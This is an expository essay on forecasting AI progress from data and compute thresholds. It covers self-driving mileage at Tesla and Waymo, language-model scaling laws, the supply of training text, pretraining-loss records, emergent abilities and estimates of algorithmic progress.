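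Even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it takes more miles than the last. On a power law with an exponent of 0.5, each nine needs 100 times as much data as the one before, and even with an exponent of 1 it needs ten times as much. Between July 2022 and May 2026, total FSD miles grew about 290-fold. If nothing else had changed, that growth would add about two and a half nines at an exponent of 1, a little over one at 0.5, and a quarter of one at 0.1, which is the sort of exponent found in speech recognition.

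Karpathy's years at Tesla suggest that other things mattered more than FSD miles. He left the month Tesla reported 35 million FSD miles, so Tesla gained the two or three nines of reliability he remembers with less than 1% of the ten billion miles. Tesla had other data, including Autopilot miles, but it also redesigned its networks during those years.

According to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), Tesla released version 15 of FSD in North America on 21 November 2026 and says it handles key safety scenarios 25 times better than the previous version. If that means 25 times fewer failures, then even if the fleet's miles had tripled between the versions, a power law would need an exponent of about 3 to explain the gain by data alone. No learning curve in the cases covered so far has an exponent close to 3. Either the figure of 25 comes from an unusually favorable set of tests, or most of the gain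 came from software changes.

### Waymo's twenty million

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By January 2020, as Kothari recounts, it had passed 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, and most of those were driven with a safety driver in the car. That total is about one five-hundredth of Musk's ten billion. If his figure is a requirement for any driverless service, Waymo had launched one without meeting it before he announced the figure, and Waymo's later crash record makes it hard to argue that the service wasn't safe.

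The milestone was much smaller than Musk's, since Waymo's cars could drive only in places the company had prepared. A fixed area removes much of the long tail. A car that never leaves Phoenix doesn't have to handle snow, mountain passes or foreign road signs, and after a few million miles it will have driven through most of the unusual junctions in its zone many times. In terms of the Good–Turing estimate, Waymo reduced the number of kinds of situation left to discover, while Tesla tried to discover them faster.

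Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar gives the precise shape of the surroundings, and radar tracks speed, even through heavy rain or fog. A car that measures the distance to a lorry directly doesn't have to learn to judge it from pictures, so it probably needs much less training data.

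Detailed maps do something similar for the parts of a road that rarely change. The car uses the map as memory, so its computer can mainly process what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A separate safety system then checks each planned movement against physical limits and traffic laws. People supply these rules, much as Wu gave KataGo ordinary code for detecting ladders, so the network doesn't have to learn everything from examples.

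Simulation can replace some of the driving needed to encounter rare events. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which other cars respond when the simulated car brakes or swerves, because recordings without those responses are of limited use. Engineers can make a car cut across three lanes of a motorway a thousand times in a day, with small variations, instead of waiting for it to happen on the road. Real driving is still needed because a simulator can leave out dangers that nobody has thought of.

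Waymo had driven more than 20 billion simulated miles by January 2026, according to CleanTechnica, so a supporter of Musk could argue that it may have needed over ten billion miles and driven most of them in simulation. But Musk gave his figure in reply to a post that called it "deeply naive" to think a rival could catch up mainly through simulation. If simulated miles count, Tesla's lead in road miles matters much less than that post claimed. Simulated miles are also very different from road miles, since a simulator can skip uneventful driving.

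Waymo has a commercial interest in presenting its own methods as the right ones. It calls using several types of sensor "indispensable", and says that its 200 million driverless miles make this clear. Those miles show that the combination works, but not that cameras alone would have failed, because Waymo never ran a camera-only driverless service. Tesla's taxis are a better test, and by late 2026 they were carrying passengers without lidar, although in smaller areas and over far fewer miles. In the last week of October, Waymo was still driving seven times as far as Tesla's taxis nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), even though Tesla had just overtaken it for a week in Austin.

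## Language models: how much text is enough, and whether it runs out

Nobody outside Tesla can plot how its software improves with mileage, but researchers have published learning curves for language models that cover a thousandfold range of training data. Forecasters of language models therefore start from much better measurements. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Researchers score this stage by the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of this figure over every token in a test text. A model that gives each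 correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and at 50% the loss falls to 0.69.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When the model was large enough and only the amount of text held it back, the loss followed a power law:

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Here D is the number of tokens. The exponent is close to the 0.0885 in Lamel's speech data. Halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much text. The loss also followed power laws in training compute and in the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

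The formula gives a loss of exactly 1 at 5.4 × 10¹³ (54 trillion) tokens, but nothing in particular happens to a model at that threshold. Kaplan and colleagues warned that this constant has no "fundamental meaning", because it depends on how one splits the text into tokens.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI used curves like these to make one of the best forecasts in the field. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. It then fitted the formula

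loss = a × C^(−b) + c

where C is training compute and c is a floor, the part of the text that no amount of training would make predictable. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results. The final loss, measured on some of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data, landed almost exactly on the curve.

Moore's extrapolation for speech was about as long as OpenAI's, a factor of roughly 4,000 to 70,000, but OpenAI had two advantages. It chose the method for its large run, so it could use the same one as in its small runs. It also predicted the quantity it had measured, not a stand-in for human performance.

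Success in predicting GPT-4's loss doesn't carry over to every use of a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls such a law a "local empirical model" because different experiments can give different slopes. People also care about which tasks a model can do, and predicting that from its loss is much harder than predicting the loss itself, especially since some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

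### Twenty tokens per parameter

Developers can also use scaling laws to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so with the same compute, a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into size. By their exponents, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute should train a model about 155 times as large on only 6.5 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

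Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so 1,000 times as much compute calls for about 32 times as much of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. Engineers adopted Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a rule.

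The two teams disagreed mainly because they set up their small runs differently. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the 2020 approach and corrected it step by step until it agreed with Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues had counted the compute incompletely, used settings that did not suit every size of model, and given every model a warm-up of 3,000 steps. A warm-up is a period at the start of training when the network changes only slowly. It took up a large part of the short runs, which made small models look worse than they were. For a thousandfold increase in compute, these details change the recommended amount of text by a factor of about five.

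The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is also less exact than the rule suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. Two gave roughly Chinchilla's proportions, but the third gave a 40-billion-parameter model for Gopher's compute budget, or about 60 tokens per parameter.

More importantly, the ratio only gives the split between parameters and tokens that minimizes loss for a fixed amount of *training* compute. It doesn't measure how much text a model needs or can use. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1,875 tokens per parameter, roughly 94 times the ratio, and Meta reported that the model was still improving at the end of training.

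Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula shows why this was sensible:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little text. For Llama 3 8B's figures, the formula gives a loss of about 1.95. A model that followed the rule would need about 60 billion parameters to match it:

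| | Llama 3 8B | Same predicted loss at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 60 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Operations for training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token in use | 16 billion | 120 billion |

The small model takes about two-thirds more compute to train but less than a seventh as much to run. After it processes about 2.8 trillion tokens, the savings from running it equal the extra compute used in training. Google said in May 2025 that its products were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, and at that rate 2.8 trillion takes about four hours. The comparison is only an illustration, because the formula comes from training runs on at most 500 billion tokens of DeepMind's text, not Meta's. But the saving is so large that a moderate error in the formula would not change the decision.

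The largest developers have made the same choice. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that these developers train frontier models on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount, to save computation during later training and when the models are in use. The 20-to-1 rule was good advice for someone who wanted the best possible model from one training run and didn't expect to use it much, but it was far too low as a forecast of how much text developers would want.

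### How many words a skill takes

Scaling laws predict an average over all kinds of text. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) examined how much text particular skills require. It compared versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, after training on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. It also included the original version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

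Researchers tested whether models preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "The cats annoy Tim" to "The cats annoys Tim". They also looked for grammatical information inside the networks, tested the models' knowledge of facts, and trained them further on tasks that require understanding a passage. Models learned most of the grammatical and semantic features from between 10 million and 100 million words of text. Common-sense knowledge and the skills needed for the harder tasks kept improving with billions of words.

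This is a much better way to set a data-volume threshold than multiplying encyclopedia articles by frames, because each number is tied to a named skill and a test. The numbers are still coarse, since no model was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so "billions" could mean two or twenty. They are also specific to RoBERTa and its training method. If a fact appears only once in a billion words, any method that has to learn it from text needs roughly that much text. But grammar appears in every sentence, so a better method could probably learn it from less.

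The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition since 2023, looks for such methods. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, more than most children have heard by the age of 13, or on at most 10 million in a smaller category. Much of the text is transcribed speech, children's books and simple articles. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first round's winning models outscored some that had trained on trillions of words. If the tests had been the milestone, the winners would have reached it with less than one ten-thousandth of the text those larger models used.

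But the tests mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, and a model that has read 100 million words still knows very little about chemistry or tax law. The winner had also gone through its small collection hundreds of times. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that an entry's score was strongly related to how much compute it used. The winning entry, GPT-BERT, learned from its text in two ways, by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words. No entry in the category for text with images beat the organisers' baseline, although pictures might seem an obvious way to make up for a shortage of words.

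For 2025, BabyLM's organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the text. The limit closes a loophole like the one in the survey question about Go. It also makes the comparison with children fairer, because children don't get 500 passes over everything they hear. But it means the 100-million-word task in 2025 was different from the one in 2023.

### When the text runs out

A forecaster can also name the amount of text at which progress will stop. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch estimated how much text exists and projected how fast training sets would grow, to find when developers would run out. They expected developers to use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

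Their 2024 revision combined the two kinds of text. By then, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as curated collections, and that developers could train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the useful stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained small models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, as Meta had.

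Villalobos and colleagues were cautious about what these estimates of supply and demand implied. In 2022 they wrote that growth *might* slow if data efficiency did not improve greatly and no new sources appeared. Others left out these conditions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "we have but one internet" and that pretraining as people knew it would end. His talk was still less gloomy than the phrase "data wall" that many commentators were using, because he also listed possible replacements, including synthetic data.

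The dates are hard to check because the leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets. Patel and Han compare a modern training run to a container ship loaded with "hundreds of trillions of tokens". If that figure is literally right, developers have already entered the 2024 range for the whole stock, about when Villalobos and colleagues expected, but without the stall that others predicted.

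### Getting more from the same text

Repetition is the simplest way to stretch a fixed stock, and researchers have measured how far it goes. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models on repeated text and found that up to four passes were almost as good as new text. After that, each pass added less. Their formula for the value of repeated text is

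equivalent fresh text = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r / 15.4)))

where U is the amount of distinct text and r is the number of repeats after the first pass.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 7.8 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| No limit | 16.4 times |

With this method, repetition can never be worth more than about 16 times the original text. Multiplying the 300 trillion tokens by 16 would count some repetition twice, because Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for some.

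The limit also depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train a model with only 200 million tokens of text but unlimited computation. With standard settings, larger models and more passes over the text eventually raised the loss, because the networks memorised the text. The team fixed this with about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorising by keeping a network's parameters small. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that this combination could reach a loss that the standard method would need about five times as much text to match. Training one much smaller model to imitate the group kept most of the gain, so a developer need not run the whole group.

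A factor of five measured on 200 million tokens may not hold at 200 trillion. But the experiment shows that the standard method was wasteful with text, which made sense while text was plentiful and compute was scarce. Wu's efficiency gains with KataGo followed the same pattern in Go.

Better text can substitute for more text. Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of public training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text cut the compute needed to reach the same score to a twelfth, and the newer methods cut it to a little over a quarter. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, the model shrinks along with the text, so a twelfth of the compute corresponds to about 3.5 times less text. A 2025 token was therefore worth several 2019 tokens in these tests, and a threshold in tokens has the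 same problem as one in miles or Go games.

Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering can even do harm when it leaves so little text that a developer has to repeat it dozens of times. They cite evidence that a larger collection of lower average quality works better in that case.

Developers can also have a model write new text. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite web pages in other styles, such as questions and answers, then trained a second model on both the originals and the rewrites, which made training about three times as fast. The rewrites add few new facts but present existing ones in forms that are easier to learn from.

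The usual objection to synthetic text is that models will get worse as they are trained on their own output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, where each generation of models learned mostly from text that the previous one had written. Rare words and unusual facts disappeared first. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added synthetic text to the original human text instead of replacing it, and the collapse did not occur. The second experiment is closer to practice, since a developer has no reason to throw the human text away. How far synthetic text can extend a stock of hundreds of trillions of tokens is still unknown, and Patel and Han did not test it.

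Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage differently. After pretraining, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in math or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model produces most of the material itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, though people or other models still have to supply the problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability, and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149. A forecast based only on the supply of human text, or only on the loss, would have missed that gain.

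### Loss since early 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its pretraining record. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wanted AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress, and to base common safety standards on it. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and one can convert each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token:

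| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Most of the fall in pretraining loss after GPT-4 is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at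 the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

A power law gives no reason to expect a sharp acceleration in progress. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage every year, which is a slightly smaller absolute amount each time. A sharp acceleration means that a developer increased compute or data much faster, found better methods, or did both.

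In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and, at the same time, use computing power that had been growing in the meantime. On this account, the loss fell so fast in 2026 partly because it should have been falling all along.

Anthropic's record fits that account fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because its loss was already falling before then, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. The factor of seven therefore describes OpenAI's record well, but it is a poor estimate of how much the whole field has sped up.

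Some of the flat stretch may come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a newer model could look worse per token without being worse at predicting the file. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this. A change in tokens around 2024 could hide some earlier progress, but it would not explain a steep fall that began two years later.

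The record gives no token count for any ability. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka said he would still love to see it plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from better use of each token. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 curves give a rough estimate of what scaling alone would take. If OpenAI's code behaved like the web pages used for those curves, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would require about seven times as much text, with a model large enough to use it, or about 37 times as much compute. A company of OpenAI's size could manage either over three and a half years, so the fall doesn't prove a breakthrough in data efficiency.

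Even so, it makes an old token count a bad guide to dates. Someone who had fitted a trend to OpenAI's progress through 2025 and converted the remaining distance into tokens and years would have forecast a wait several times too long. If better methods caused part of the fall, the forecast number of tokens would also have been too high.

Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is also a threshold, but it is measured in loss instead of tokens. Loss is a better measure because it already reflects the quality of the text, the number of passes and the training method. The weak part is inferring ability from loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing about the chart, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". OpenAI knows that one model with a loss of 0.76 produced important mathematics, but it has no such observation for 0.70.

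Changes in loss have also failed to track changes in ability. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the later part of that period, Epoch AI's capability index rose from 127 for GPT-4o to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro (Epoch's table puts o3 at 147, slightly below Lorica's figure). After GPT-5.2, the loss began to fall steeply, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model that reasons through a problem over thousands of tokens can solve it without being much better at predicting the next token.

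In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica, citing Anthropic's response, notes that if companies agreed to a limit on loss as a safety rule, they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and their models could keep getting more capable without crossing the limit.

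## Language models: the training size at which abilities appear

Loss falls smoothly as developers train larger models, but scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rise quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and listed the training run in which each ability first appeared. It measured scale mainly by training compute, in FLOP (arithmetic operations).

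| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences (Word in Context) | Google's PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

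Forecasters can easily turn such a table into a forecast by treating the compute of the first success as a requirement and working out when developers will be able to afford it. If compute grows about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, going from the first row to the last takes a little over three years. Wei and colleagues came close to making a forecast when they wrote that answering questions across many subjects "might require scaling up past this threshold", meaning the compute in the MMLU row. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei concluded more loosely that further scaling would unlock more abilities, without giving sizes or dates.

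But Wei and colleagues also warned that these figures were not fixed for each ability. In their own data, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, did not, even though both were at least twice as large and were trained with more compute. They suggested that PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages, might be part of the reason.

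The figures are also coarse. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used about 13 times as much compute as the next largest, which had 13 billion parameters, so the threshold for adding four-digit numbers could lie anywhere between the two.

The opposite mistake is to call for a new method when a larger training run would be enough. Moore was right that speech recognition needed a new method, but the Word in Context test did not. When GPT-3 failed the test, its developers suspected the design of the network or the way they had trained it, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute.

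### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer takes L steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

For an answer with ten steps, this gives:

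| Accuracy per step | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a task with ten independent steps that must all be correct, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per step raises its score only from 0.1% to about 11%. The much smaller improvement from 90% to 99% adds 55 points. A short test can hide the earliest progress, since a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

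Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting wrong digits instead of marking each answer right or wrong, and the same outputs then showed steady improvement with model size. When they kept the strict marking but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

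Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy per step still has to rise. Going from 90% to 99% means cutting the loss on each step about tenfold. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to web text, a tenfold cut in loss would take about 34 billion times as much text. The loss on the digits of a sum must therefore fall much faster than the loss on text in general. It may fall smoothly, but a forecaster has to measure how fast it falls on each task separately.

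Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that strict scoring often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 "and nothing else", and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. On a task that involves converting words from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss bends sharply. On other tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones up to some size, and then the score rises sharply. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very useful if it could predict a larger model's strict score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

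*Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested. For forecasting, whether small models give any warning of a jump matters more than whether the jump is "real". In arithmetic they do, and someone who counted correct digits would have seen the ability coming. Wei's objection still applies to the milestone, which is normally a complete answer, because small differences in accuracy per step become large differences in success on the whole answer. In a task with 100 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives a 37% success rate and 99.9% gives 90%. As in Karpathy's march of nines, a forecaster who is wrong by one nine will be wrong about whether the system is usable.

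### Loss as a guide to ability

An ability may appear at a particular loss rather than at a particular model size or amount of compute. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested three of these models repeatedly during training, on 12 sets of questions. At the same loss, a small model trained on a lot of text scored nearly the same as a large model trained on less.

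On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and school maths problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed near chance (25% on MMLU, which has four options per question) until the loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues also tried two smoother scores on the exam questions, to see whether all-or-nothing marking had created the threshold. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities across all the options, improved earlier, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that switches from confident guesses to giving each of four options 25% gets a better Brier score without getting better at picking the right one. The experiment is good evidence that all-or-nothing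 marking does not explain every threshold.

A threshold in loss is still hard to use. The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used, and models of different sizes need different amounts of text to reach it. Du and colleagues also point out that nobody can find the next threshold by extrapolating from the scores of models that haven't reached it. The researchers learned where MMLU scores start to rise by training models past that point.

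*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further complication with multiple-choice tests. Loss depends on the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. If a model gives the correct answer 30% and the other three 25%, 25% and 20%, it answers correctly. If the other three get 40%, 20% and 10%, it answers wrongly, although its loss on the correct answer is the same. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change as models grow.

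Researchers have since tried the two-stage method that Wei described, which predicts a large model's loss from its compute and then its score from its loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews this work. Task accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when one team trains all the models the same way, but the trend frequently breaks down across models that different developers trained differently, which is the situation most outside forecasters face.

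### MMLU on less and less compute

A published threshold can go out of date quickly, as the one for MMLU did. In Wei and colleagues' data, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

| Year | Model | Training compute | MMLU result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | above chance |
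| 2023 | Meta's LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | less than GPT-3 | better than GPT-3 |
| 2024 | Du and colleagues' model, 6 billion parameters | at most 1.1 × 10²³ | above chance |
| 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | about the same as GPT-3 | far better than GPT-3 |

Du and colleagues attribute LLaMA's result to more training text and better filtering. The figure for their own model covers the whole training run, so the model must have risen above chance with less compute. Their account implies that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters also rose above chance. Its whole training run took about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-3's.

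The last row comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which used OpenAI's models to estimate that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of two to five each year. The series is difficult to continue into 2026 because developers often don't publish their training compute and because benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them.

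Other researchers have estimated the same kind of fall across many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with Meta's LLaMA families. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked for the least compute any model used to reach each of several scores between 2023 and 2025.

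| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed for the same performance |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times (90% interval about 1.5 to 64) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 to 8 times |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining, while MIRI's figure also includes later training. MIRI also measured how fast others catch up with an ability that some model already has, which is easier than reaching it first. A commenter on the full version of MIRI's post thought it plausible that the cost of reaching benchmark scores falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thought this rate overstated progress in algorithms. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests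 without making it much better at anything else.

Some of the fall comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. The 3% figure leaves out most of what DistilBERT depended on, because the teacher had to be trained first, and the same is true of the ten minutes of transcribed speech used for wav2vec 2.0, which leaves out most of what that system depended on.

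These rates greatly lower old thresholds. Over four years, GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP shrinks to about 4 × 10²¹ if the requirement falls threefold a year, and to 3 × 10¹⁹ if it falls tenfold. At fifty times a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it shrinks to 5 × 10¹⁶, which the graphics card that Pascutto timed in 2017 could in principle do in under two hours. Nobody expects two hours on that card to produce a model that can answer law and medicine questions, so a rate that high can't hold for every ability and every size of model.

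### Savings that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed later improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors, to see how much compute each had saved. Most had saved less than half. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, predicted that all the changes together would cut compute by a factor of 21.7. The measured factor was only 7.9.

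They then compared the LSTM with the Transformer at a range of training sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. This happens whenever two power laws have different exponents. Suppose the loss falls with an exponent of 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, from the same starting point. The new method needs C^0.8 compute to match the old one at compute C, a reduction by a factor of C^0.2. That factor grows tenfold with each 100,000-fold increase in C.

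Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 reduced the compute needed for small training runs by a factor of less than 100, but by a factor of about 3,360 for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training text together account for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

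If this is right, a threshold falls faster for some developers than for others. The same discoveries may have cut the requirement for some ability a thousandfold for a laboratory with a large budget, but much less for a student with one computer. It also means that past reductions don't guarantee future ones. Today's models keep getting more efficient relative to an LSTM as developers scale them up, even if nobody invents anything, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer of the same size may not change at all.

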